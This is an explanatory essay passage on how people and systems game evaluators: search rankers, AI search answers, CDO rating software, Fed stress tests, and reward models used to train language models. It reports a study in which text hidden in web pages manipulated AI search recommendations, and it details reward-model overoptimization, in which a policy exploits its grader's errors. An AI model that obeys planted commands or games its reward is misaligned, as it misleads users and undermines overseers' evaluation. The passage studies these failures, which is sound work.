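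These contests may make rising in the rankings look easier than it is, because a real page usually has to rank well for many search phrases at once. In another set of student contests, *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) found this harder when the ranker was a neural network than when it used a list of hand-designed features. There is some evidence that real page owners behave like the students. *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics* (2020) found similar patterns of change in past versions of real web pages, although the researchers couldn't tell whether the owners were trying to rank for the phrases studied.

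### Language models as authors

Later contests replaced some or all of the students with language models. In *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025), the models competed against students and were better at raising a text's rank.

In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) ran contests in which every author was a language model and compared them with an earlier contest among students. Annotators judged whether each winning text was valid, stuffed with keywords or spam. On a scale from 0 to 3, the models' winning texts averaged between 2.3 and 2.7 for quality, and the students' between 2.05 and 2.15. But the models' texts were slightly less relevant and more alike. In a longer contest among five copies of Google's Gemma model, only about half the texts were still distinct by the end.

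Telling the models not to copy made their texts more varied but, in most rounds, slightly lower in quality and relevance. Copying evidently spreads good features as well as bad ones.

In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts that a particular ranker would rank highly. They simulated 450 competitions of 30 rounds each, then trained a small Mistral model to write more like the highest-ranked text in each round and less like the lowest-ranked one. In new competitions against various models without this training, the trained model came first in 60 per cent of rounds, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

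Some of this was real improvement. In the first round, annotators found the trained model's texts significantly more relevant than those of its untrained rivals. Its texts also generally stayed closer in meaning to the original. The advantage in relevance shrank over the 30 rounds as the rivals learned from the rankings.

### The 2024 leak

On March 13, 2024, an automated program published internal Google documentation to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Search Engine Land's *Google responds to leak*. In May, the files reached Rand Fishkin, co-founder of the research company SparkToro, and became public knowledge.

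The leaked Google documentation covers 2,596 modules with 14,014 attributes, according to Search Engine Land's *HUGE Google Search document leak reveals inner workings of ranking algorithm*. An attribute is roughly a piece of information that Google's systems can store about a page or site, such as "siteAuthority". The files also mention Navboost, a system that uses data on which results people click. An SEO specialist quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2024) pointed out that Google had denied using many of these features, and Android Authority also reported a mismatch between the files and Google's public advice.

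The files don't include the weights, so they don't show how much any attribute matters or whether the ranker uses it. Google confirmed that the files were real but warned that some might be outdated or incomplete.

The people who fooled e-rater had a short list of features and an explanation of how the program used them, but a hotel owner who tested one of Google's attributes each week would need about 270 years to test them all. The attributes' names could still help her choose what to test. If Google scores the authority of whole sites, for example, she might try to get her hotel mentioned on a well-known travel site instead of rewriting her own page again.

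Nobody seems to have measured whether the leak changed rankings or increased spam. Its effect would be hard to isolate because Google keeps changing its ranker and website owners keep changing their pages for other reasons.

### Writing for AI answers

Search engines increasingly answer questions themselves, using a language model that reads several pages and writes a reply citing some of them. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" in *GEO* (2023) for attempts to make a page more prominent in these answers.

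The researchers assembled 10,000 questions and, for each one they tested, gave GPT-3.5-turbo the top five Google results. A language model rewrote one of the five pages in one of nine ways, and the researchers compared the answers before and after the rewrite. Their main measure was the share of the answer's words that came from that page, with words in earlier sentences counting more. In a ten-sentence answer, a word in the last sentence counts about 0.4 times as much as a word in the first.

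| Change to the page | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Added quotations | 27.2% |
| Added statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent prose | 24.7% |
| Added citations | 24.6% |
| Added keywords | 17.7% |

The rise from 19.3 to 27.2 per cent is the source of the common claim that these methods increase visibility by "up to 40%". Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, explains that this doesn't mean 40 per cent more visitors, because the page was already one of the five that the model read and nobody measured clicks. The shares also add up to 100 per cent, so a page can gain only if others lose. Adding citations more than doubled the share of fifth-ranked pages but cut that of first-ranked pages by 30 per cent.

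Aggarwal and colleagues also tested Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine. They report gains of up to 37 per cent in a page's prominence as rated by a language model, and up to 22 per cent on the word-based measure. They uploaded the pages to Perplexity as files, so the test didn't show whether it would have found them on the web.

The experiment also did not strictly check whether the added statistics and quotations were true. A page's share of the answer can rise whether the added evidence is real, which makes the page better, or invented, which makes it worse.

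### Does it work outside the first experiment?

Later results are much less encouraging for website owners. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested such rewrites on about 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents, covering news, debates, general web questions, shop products, books and video games, and measured whether the model cited a page earlier after the rewrite. By Martinez's count, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject produced a significant gain. The gains also shrank as more competing pages adopted the same method. Moving a page higher in the list that the model reads, which is the aim of ordinary SEO, helped far more.

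Rewriting a page to appeal to a language model can backfire if the search engine becomes less likely to retrieve the page, because the model then never sees it. Martinez describes a 2026 experiment, SAGEO Arena, in which the search engine first had to find the page among 171,003 documents. Optimising only the main text made pages about 9 per cent less likely to reach the top 20, and 6 per cent less likely to be cited in the final answer.

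Hidden commands are a stronger method. In a 2025 study that Martinez cites, researchers raised the rate at which AI search recommended a fictitious camera from 34 to 59.4 per cent by planting text designed to manipulate the model's preferences. The researchers controlled the pages, and the search products have changed since, so the study shows that the weakness existed but not how common such attacks are.

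Evidence about visitors is scarce. On one website in Martinez's survey, visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold after the owners optimised some of the pages. But visits to the untouched pages had already risen 3.5-fold because more people were using ChatGPT. In a statistical comparison, the changes multiplied visits by an estimated 1.82, but a stricter check couldn't rule out chance.

AI answers also vary so much that a single test reveals little. A 45-day study of four AI search engines found that when an engine answered the same question twice, only about 34 to 42 per cent of all the sources it cited appeared in both answers. The figure was similar when the answers came within 24 hours of each other.

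Suppose an engine cites the hotel in 30 per cent of its answers, and an edit raises this to 40 per cent. If the owner checks eight answers before the edit and eight after, the standard error of the difference is about 24 percentage points, more than twice the gain itself. She would need about 180 answers before and 180 after for the gain to be twice its standard error. An SEO agency can collect that many automatically, so the randomness is a much bigger obstacle for an owner who types in questions herself.

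### New rankers and spam rules

Changing the ranker can make past tests less useful. Mordo, Dekel and colleagues tried this with their trained model. The version that had won 60 per cent of rounds won only 27 to 29 per cent when they switched to three other rankers. But a version trained on a different ranker still won 44 to 58 per cent of rounds under rankers it had never encountered. If the old and new rankers reward the same things, whether real quality or text that exploits a shared weakness, much of what an author has learned still works. Frequent changes can also lower an honest owner's ranking when she has done nothing differently.

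Search engines also forbid particular tactics. Google's spam policies prohibit keyword stuffing, hidden text and buying links to improve a site's rank, and a site that breaks them may rank lower or be removed from the results. Such rules work best against tactics that leave a recognisable trace, and they hardly apply to an owner who rewrites her page in ordinary prose to resemble the top-ranked page.

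The same problem arises with AI search. Martinez reports that one defence, which compares the retrieved documents with one another, reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80 per cent with little loss of accuracy. But in another study, some ordinary-looking rewrites evaded both a word filter and a check for unnatural text. Stricter filters could penalise small businesses that legitimately describe their own products.

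### Delaying the result of a test

Google has also patented a way to make tests misleading. Ross Koningstein invented the method, and the patent office granted the patent in August 2012, according to *Will Google Use Social Engineering to Fight Search Engine Spam?*. The earliest application dates from June 2005.

Normally, a page's rank changes as soon as the search engine processes new information. Under the patented method, the page passes through a transition period first. In the patent's example, a spammer's changes ought to raise a page's score from 0.60 to 0.66. The search engine can respond in several ways:

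- It can raise the score gradually, so that the full effect takes about 70 days to appear.
- It can lower the score for about 20 days before letting it rise to 0.66.
- It can add random changes, especially if the page already looks suspicious.

The search engine then monitors how the owner responds. A spammer may undo their changes if they see the page fall, or add more keywords or links if they see no result. If either reaction repeatedly follows the artificial movements in rank, the search engine treats it as evidence of spam. A patent on this method doesn't show that Google ever used it.

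If each change takes 70 days to show a result, someone with a single page can run only about five tests a year. But a spammer with 100 similar sites can test 100 changes at the same time. Choosing the delay at random for each site makes any one result unreliable, but the spammer can make the same change on many sites and average the results. He can also copy whichever page currently ranks first, which requires no tests.

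The method would also harm honest owners. If our hotel owner adds accurate room prices and her page falls for 20 days, she may conclude that the prices were a mistake and remove them. Searchers would then lose useful information, and she would have reacted just as the patent expects a spammer to react. The method detects people who watch their rank closely, including many who run good websites.

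## Credit ratings and bank stress tests with a published model

The leaked Google files listed thousands of attributes but no weights. In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) revealed much more by giving away the software behind some of its ratings. Anyone putting together a deal could run the program as often as they liked before asking S&P for a rating.

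S&P grades bonds by how likely investors are to get their money back. The grades run from AAA, the safest, through AA, A and BBB to BB, B and CCC, and investors call anything below BBB junk. Many pension funds have rules against buying bonds below a certain grade, and banks and insurers need less capital if they hold highly rated bonds. But in 2007 only five non-financial companies had a AAA rating, so investors wanted more AAA securities than ordinary companies could supply.

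### Making AAA securities from junk loans

A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) can fill that gap. A company created for the purpose buys a pool of loans or bonds and pays for it by selling slices, called tranches, to investors. When borrowers default, the bottom tranche bears the losses until nothing is left of it, and then the next tranche up starts to lose money.

Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The alchemy of CDO credit ratings*, describe a deal from 2003, Octagon Investment Partners V, which held $300 million of mostly junk-rated loans:

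| Slice | Size | Losses on the pool before this slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | $236.25 million | $63.75 million |
| A | $21 million | $42.75 million |
| BBB | $15 million | $27.75 million |
| BB | $4.5 million | $23.25 million |
| Unrated | $23.25 million | None |

If the pool lost $30 million, the bottom two slices would disappear and the BBB investors would lose $2.25 million. The AAA investors would lose nothing until losses passed 21 per cent of the pool.

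This protects them well if the loans fail for separate reasons, but the AAA slice is much riskier if one recession can ruin a large share of the borrowers. Its grade therefore depends heavily on the rating model's assumptions about defaults happening together.

### A free copy of the rating model

S&P's model rated a slice in five steps:

1. Give each loan a probability of default, based on its type, rating and maturity.
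2. Assume how strongly defaults are correlated. From December 2005, the figure for companies was 0.15 within a sector and 0.05 between sectors.
3. Simulate the pool many times to find out how often each level of defaults occurs.
4. Find the level that the pool exceeds no more often than a company bond with the desired grade defaults. For AAA, that was 0.14 per cent of the time over seven years. In a typical deal, this meant that the AAA slice had to survive defaults on 41 per cent of the pool.
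5. Check in a simulation of the deal's payments that the slice's investors would still get all their money at that level.

A cushion of 21 per cent can be enough to cover defaults on 41 per cent of the pool, because lenders usually recover part of a bad loan. If they recover half, the pool loses 20.5 per cent.

S&P distributed the CDO Evaluator software free to arrangers, the firms that put the deals together. One of its outputs, "excess collateral", showed what share of the assets could be removed while the rest still supported a given rating. As Benmelech and Dlugosz point out, arrangers therefore largely knew what ratings they would get before S&P's committee began its review.

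An arranger could also use the software to find assets whose risk the software underrated. Suppose a pool contains two equal loans, each with a 10 per cent chance of default, and the senior slice loses money only if both default. If ρ is the correlation between the defaults, the probability that both default is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. For two loans in the same sector, S&P's figure of 0.15 gives 2.35 per cent. Replacing one of them with a loan from another sector lowers the correlation to 0.05 and the probability to 1.45 per cent, so the arranger can sell a larger AAA slice.

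But if all these borrowers depend on the same housing market, and the true correlation is 0.3 whatever their sector, the probability is 3.7 per cent both before and after the swap. The arranger can exploit the model's error without knowing about it, by trying different pools and keeping whichever supports the largest AAA slice.

### 531 very similar deals

Benmelech and Dlugosz collected data on 3,912 slices of 531 CDOs backed by company loans and issued between 2000 and September 2007. By value, 71 per cent of the securities were rated AAA, although the loans behind them had an average rating of B+. All but one of the deals had a AAA slice, and in half of them that slice made up between 68 and 75 per cent of the total. Four combinations of grades accounted for 63 per cent of the deals.

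Arrangers may have used a standard template to get the highest rating at the lowest cost. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it. Dividing a pool of junk loans into tranches can produce AAA securities even if nobody exploits the rating model, and investors may have preferred familiar structures because they take less time to analyse.

Arrangers apparently didn't always push the model to its limit. The typical AAA slice had to survive defaults on about 41 per cent of the pool, but in the arrangers' own simulations it could survive about 48 per cent. If the model's AAA requirement had been the only limit, arrangers could have made many of these slices larger.

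### Ratings that departed from the model

Arrangers could get more than the rating model allowed, because the software alone did not determine the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed larger AAA slices than its main model implied. The adjustments were hard to explain by the factors that might have justified them, and were largest for deals where the model supported the smallest AAA slices.

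Suppose the model supports a AAA slice of 60 per cent for one deal and 70 per cent for another, and the agency allows 72 per cent for both. The deals then look equally safe, but the agency has adjusted the first upward by 12 percentage points and the second by only 2. Griffin and Tang found that deals with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

Such adjustments could make deals look alike without any arranger tuning a pool to the software. Access may still have mattered, because an arranger who knows the model's output also knows how large an adjustment to ask for. Griffin and Tang's results don't show whether this happened.

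### How much was due to access?

The ratings of CDOs and similar securities collapsed from 2007. Benmelech and Dlugosz, in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, count more than 2,000 downgrades in November 2007 alone. Over the whole crisis, more than 11,000 downgrades affected securities rated AAA.

None of these studies measures how much of the collapse came from access to the software, which would require comparing arrangers who had it with similar ones who didn't. The nearest available comparison is between types of collateral. CDO Evaluator covered both company loans and asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by mortgages, but by early 2009 the CDOs backed by company loans had held up much better. Access alone therefore wasn't enough to cause a collapse on the scale of the mortgage-related deals.

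*The Story of the CDO Market Meltdown* (2009), a study of 735 CDOs backed by asset-backed securities, attributes their poor performance mainly to low-quality assets from 2006 and 2007 that depended on American housing. It also finds that the choice of underwriter mattered and that the rating agencies had misjudged the risks. But the effect of giving arrangers the agencies' software can't be completely separated from the effect of its wrong assumptions, because arrangers could use the software to look for assets whose risk it underestimated.

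Fees may also have played a part. The issuer of a CDO pays for its ratings and can choose the most lenient agency, which is another way of selecting the best of several scores. According to NBER's *The Credit Rating Crisis*, a research summary by Benmelech, S&P updated its criteria in December 2005 and warned of possible downgrades for 35 slices from 18 deals. Fourteen of those deals had ratings only from S&P, which suggests their issuers may have shopped around. Three finance professors claim that S&P and Moody's inflated their ratings to keep business, according to GlobalCapital's *Study Focuses On CDO Credit Ratings*. However, most CDO slices overall had ratings from at least two agencies, which left less room for shopping.

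The evidence is strongest for wrong assumptions about housing, fairly strong for the agency's discretion, and only suggestive for fees and access. Access probably made the other errors worse by letting arrangers repeat them in deal after deal.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the American central bank, estimates how far each large bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, would fall in a hypothetical recession. It long kept much of the model it uses for these estimates secret. In the scenario it proposed for 2026, unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by 29 per cent and share prices fall by more than half.

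Since 2020, the stress test result has helped set how much capital each bank must hold. Suppose a bank's capital falls from 12 to 9.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets at the worst point of the test, and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5 per cent. It must then hold a "stress capital buffer" of 3 per cent on top of the basic minimum. A bank that can lower its projected losses can pay more to its shareholders, although the buffer can't go below 2.5 per cent.

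The Fed announced the scenario before each test, but until 2018 it described its models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began to reveal more about the key variables and show how its models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios.

Banks found ways to game the tests even without the full models. Michael Barr, a Fed governor who formerly led its bank supervision, gives an example from the late 2010s in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025). Some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the test. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. But in a real downturn, renewing them would have become too expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the practice.

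### A safe asset and a risky one

Leitner and Williams (2020) use a simple model in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* to compare the drawbacks of secrecy and disclosure. The example below uses their set-up with invented numbers.

A bank has $100 million to invest. A safe asset always pays back $100 million. A risky asset pays $200 million in normal times. In a crisis, which has a 20 per cent chance of happening, it pays $80 million if it is sound and $20 million if it is dangerous. Half of all risky assets are sound. The bank knows which kind it has found, but the regulator doesn't.

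On average, the bank gains $76 million more from a sound risky asset than from the safe one, and $64 million more from a dangerous one, so it wants the risky asset in either case. But a bank that runs short of cash in a crisis also harms others, for example by cutting off lending. If that harm is $350 million, the 20 per cent chance of a crisis makes the average harm $70 million. Society then gains $6 million from a sound asset and loses $6 million from a dangerous one.

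The regulator's model passes 80 per cent of sound assets and 20 per cent of dangerous ones. A bank that fails the test has to switch to the safe asset and also suffers a loss, such as a fall in its share price.

If the regulator publishes the model, the bank runs it first and invests whenever the asset would pass, even if the bank knows the asset is dangerous. Society gains $1.8 million on average.

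If the model is secret, the bank has to weigh the risk of failing. Suppose failure costs it $40 million. With a sound asset, it expects to gain $52.8 million (0.8 × 76 − 0.2 × 40). With a dangerous one, it expects to lose $19.2 million (0.2 × 64 − 0.8 × 40), so it chooses the safe asset instead. Society's average gain rises to $2.4 million.

But if failure costs the bank $400 million, it expects to lose $19.2 million even with a sound asset, so it never takes the risk and society gains nothing. As with the price of opacity in lending, secrecy causes this loss because people misjudge or fear a rule they can't see.

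The regulator can fix this by making the secret test easier. Suppose it now passes 95 per cent of sound assets and 40 per cent of dangerous ones. Society's average gains, in millions of dollars, are:

| Test | Failure costs the bank $40 million | Failure costs the bank $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Secret | 2.4 | 0 |
| Secret and easier | 1.65 | 2.85 |

Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is always better than full disclosure if the regulator can choose the best pass mark for each bank. In the table, the bank that fears failure needs the easier test, and the other bank needs the harder one because the easier test tempts it to buy dangerous assets.

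A regulator that must use one pass mark for everyone can't set a mark that suits both banks. If the banks differ enough, full disclosure is the better choice. The two banks in the table don't differ that much, since the easier secret test gives a total of 4.5, compared with 3.6 for the published one.

Partial disclosure can also help. The regulator might promise to tell the bank whenever its model rates an asset very highly. If the bank hears nothing, it infers that the asset is less likely to pass and becomes more cautious. But if it hears that the rating is high, it will invest even when it knows the asset is dangerous. Leitner and Williams find in the published version of *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that some disclosure may be best when banks have a strong appetite for risk or when capital shortfalls do little harm.

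Their theory takes the quality of the regulator's model as given, but outsiders might find mistakes in a published model. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents anyone from independently checking the Fed's models, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show that inaccurate models could lead to costly misallocation of banks' resources.

### The 2025 proposals

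In December 2024, banking associations sued the Fed over the secrecy of its bank stress tests. *Fed agrees to unveil stress-test models in transparency U-turn* reports that the two sides paused the case in May 2025, when the Fed agreed to disclose its models. On October 24, 2025, the Fed asked for public comment on the models and a new process for disclosing them every year.

*Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025), describes a plan for the Fed to publish each model's equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and limitations. The Fed would also invite comments on each year's scenario and on any material change to the models before using it.

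Supporters of disclosure argue partly that it is fairer to banks. Michelle Bowman, who leads the Fed's bank supervision, said in the Federal Reserve (2025) announcement that the proposals would promote due process and that capital requirements shouldn't be "shielded from meaningful public scrutiny". ABA Banking Journal (2025) quotes her complaining that the results varied unreasonably from year to year and that banks had no meaningful way to appeal.

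The other main argument is that banks could plan better. A bank thinking of expanding its credit-card business could estimate how much capital the new loans would require. The staff memo adds that academics and analysts could suggest improvements to the models, and that investors could judge a bank's risks more accurately.

### Crowding into underrated assets

Barr cast the only vote against the proposals. His main worry about gaming is that banks will move into assets whose risks the models underestimate (Barr, 2025, *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*).

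Suppose the published model predicts that one type of loan will lose 4 per cent in a recession and another type 6 per cent, but the first type would actually lose 8 per cent. A bank that moves $10 billion from the second type to the first lowers its projected losses by $200 million and raises its true losses by the same amount. If ten banks do this, they add $2 billion to losses in the next recession, all on the same type of loan.

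Even partial disclosure could lead banks to hold similar portfolios. In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Duke University, 2020), a summary of their paper, Leitner and Williams suggest that the hypothetical portfolios the Fed began publishing in 2019 could become benchmarks that too many banks copy.

The Fed would also find it harder to correct a mistake quickly. Under the proposal, it must seek comments before making any material model change, meaning one that could alter any bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average by 0.1. Barr expects banks to object to whatever raises their requirements and keep quiet about risks the models miss, making the models steadily more lenient. Aiken and colleagues concede that disclosure could delay changes while risks build up, and could lead banks to rely on the same models.

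The amount of capital at stake is disputed. According to Barr, the proposed changes to the models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 and 2025 tests. Staff estimated in their memo that all the proposed changes together would have reduced required buffers by only about 0.23 percentage points on average, because new models of banks' revenue would offset most of the effect. Barr doubts that the offset will last, since the revenue model relies partly on the banks' own estimates, which they have an incentive to make too optimistic. Neither figure includes the effect of gaming, which the proposal doesn't quantify.

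### Safeguards against gaming

The Fed's proposal would make some forms of gaming harder. The test would use balance sheets from September 30, about two weeks before the Fed released the proposed scenario, so banks couldn't rearrange their assets to suit it. But the models would change little from year to year, and the Fed would publish guides to future scenarios. For instance, commercial property prices in the scenarios would always fall by 30 to 45 per cent. A bank could therefore prepare for a typical scenario before seeing the actual one.

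Supervisors can also look for suspicious changes. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes an assurance that supervisors will monitor banks' portfolios through regular examinations. Such monitoring could catch a sudden purchase of recession hedges, but a gradual move into loans whose risk the model underestimates might look like an ordinary business decision.

A bank's own risk models can provide a second assessment of its risks, but Barr fears that banks will invest less in them and concentrate on the Fed's models.

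Barr would prefer to remove the incentive to game the stress test by separating it from capital requirements. The Fed would set capital buffers by a general rule, high enough that overall capital would not fall, and use secret and more varied stress tests to look for weaknesses. He acknowledges that requirements would then reflect each bank's risks less closely.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

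In February 2026, the Fed froze the existing buffers until 2027, when it could calculate new ones with models that took account of public comments (Federal Reserve, 2026). Barr dissented again. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (Barr, 2026), he called the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted, because the buffers would no longer reflect the banks' latest risks.

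*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' total capital fell by less in that year's test than in any other since the 2020 reform. This isn't good evidence of gaming, because the freeze meant that a better result couldn't lower a bank's buffer, and Barr had already described the proposed scenario as mild compared with earlier ones.

The Fed approved the reforms by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The final rules largely follow the 2025 proposals (Bao, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, in Chinese). Banks with large trading operations will face two different market shocks each year, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

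From 2028, the Fed will also average each bank's two latest results, and it expects the reforms to make capital requirements about 50 per cent less volatile. Averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change if results varied independently from year to year, because each new result replaces the one from two years earlier and the average changes by half the difference between them.

Averaging won't correct a model that underestimates the risk of the same loans every year. With averaging, only half of any increase in a bank's risk shows up in its buffer at first. Since the Fed won't calculate new buffers until 2027, nobody can yet measure how banks will respond to the published models when their capital requirements depend on them.

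## Language models trained against a reward model

A bank can run the Fed's published model as often as staff time allows, but a language model in training has far more contact with its evaluator. A program scores nearly every answer the model writes and adjusts the model after each batch. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company trained a model to reason. The last stage took 1,700 steps, and only the final 400 used scores from models of human preference. If each step used 512 answers, as in an earlier stage, those 400 steps would have produced about 200,000 scored answers. Nearly all of them would be adaptive submissions, because earlier scores had already changed the model that wrote them.

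### From human choices to a score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. It then has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a reward model on these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number.
3. The language model, now called the policy, writes new answers. The reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

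The second step typically relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which Arena also uses for its votes. If one answer scores *s* points more than another, the predicted chance that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). A one-point lead means 73 per cent, and a two-point lead means 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit people's choices as well as possible.

A reward model scores the answers in the third step because people would be too slow and expensive. It was trained on people's judgments of answers from the original model, but it has to score answers from a policy that keeps changing.

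Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks one, much as the student picked the best of her ten drafts.

### How far the policy has moved

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the original. Dividing an answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the original gives a ratio. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the new policy's answers, and it is zero if the policy has not changed.

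Suppose the original model chose equally often between two answers, and the trained policy chooses the first 90 per cent of the time. The KL divergence is 0.9 × log(1.8) + 0.1 × log(0.2), or about 0.37. (Logarithms here are natural ones, and the unit is the nat.)

For best-of-*n*, the standard formula is

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

This gives 1.4 for ten answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Beyond the first few answers, multiplying *n* by ten adds about 2.3.

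### A model in place of people

To find out when quality starts to fall, researchers would need human judgments at many points along the way, which would be expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, instead used the "gold" model mentioned earlier, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. They then trained the proxies, smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels.

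They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters ranked "A sponge" highest among ten answers, but ranked an answer about a tornado highest among a hundred. The proxy's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Results for single questions were erratic, but averages over many questions followed smooth curves. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence. The average gold reward, measured from zero at the start, was close to

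*d*(*a* − *b* *d*) for best-of-*n*, and

*d*(*a* − *b* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, *a* describes how fast quality rises at first, and *b* describes how strongly overoptimization then reduces it.

### Finding the peak

For best-of-*n*, the gold reward is *ad* − *bd*². Its slope, *a* − 2*bd*, reaches zero at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where the gold reward is *a*²/(4*b*).

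Take *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2, which are illustrative values and not measurements. The peak is at *d* = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25. Solving log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n* = 6.25 gives an *n* of about 1,400, and the gold reward there is 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. Other values of *n* give:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
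| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

In this example, a hundred answers give 94 per cent of the possible gain, so a developer who doesn't know where the peak is loses little by stopping early.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using results for up to 1,000 answers. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 answers, and the formula predicted the results well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

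With reinforcement learning, the peak is at log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4 (again illustrative values), *d* is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20. The formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

A KL divergence of 20 means different things for the two methods. Best-of-*n* only selects among answers the original model would write, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy produced by the previous step. Reinforcement learning therefore moved much further from the original model, both to improve the answers and to overoptimize them. Plots of the gold score against the proxy score looked more alike for the two methods, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

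### Bigger proxies, more data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies did better. As proxy size increased, *b* fell smoothly, and for reinforcement learning *a* hardly changed. In the best-of-*n* formula, halving *b* with *a* fixed doubles both the distance to the peak and the peak's height.

Training on more comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, while quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons helped substantially.

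Policy size mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes.

Developers commonly try to prevent overoptimization with a KL penalty. The policy maximises the reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, so a larger β keeps it closer to that model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. For example, a run that settled at a KL divergence of 20 under the penalty would have about the same gold reward as a run without the penalty had when it passed 20. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, so it widened the gap between them.

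Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can limit how much training changes the policy, but the developer still has to determine where that limit should be.

### Why noise alone can't make quality fall

A noisy reward model exaggerates progress, but ordinary noise can't turn progress into decline. Gao and colleagues show this for a score that is the sum of quality and independent noise. If both are normally distributed, answers with a score of *s* have an average quality of

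mean quality + (*s* − mean score) × *V*q/(*V*q + *V*n),

where *V*q is the variance of quality and *V*n the variance of the noise.

Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances are 1 and 0.25, so the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. An answer that scores 3 points above the mean is then expected to be 2.4 points better than the mean, with noise accounting for the other 0.6. If all answers were equally good, like the student's drafts, the fraction would be zero and noise would account for the whole difference.

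The fraction can never be negative, so a higher score can't mean lower average quality. But the gold reward did fall, so something else must have caused the drop. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. The grader that came to reward length without limit is an example.

Noise can do more damage if its distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors have a much heavier tail than quality and are independent of it, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings average quality back to where it started. The top answers then score highly because of enormous errors, and their quality is ordinary. If the errors have light tails and are independent of quality, the optimised policy can become arbitrarily good.

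A KL penalty doesn't solve the heavy-tail problem. Suppose a fault in the reward model gives one answer in 10,000 a score of 10,000, while all the others score about zero. A policy that gives such answers one time in 1,000 raises its average score from 1 to 10 without improving its other answers, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.001.

Kwa and colleagues found that two public reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and searched for text that one of the models scored unusually highly. Producing the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would raise a policy's average score by less than 0.03 and add about 13 nats of KL divergence. That result is reassuring about the reward model they searched, but it doesn't rule out overoptimization, because real errors probably aren't independent of quality.

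### The same curve without a reward model

Some developers skip the reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), they train the policy directly on the human choices, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. In basic DPO, the policy never gets a score for an answer it has written.

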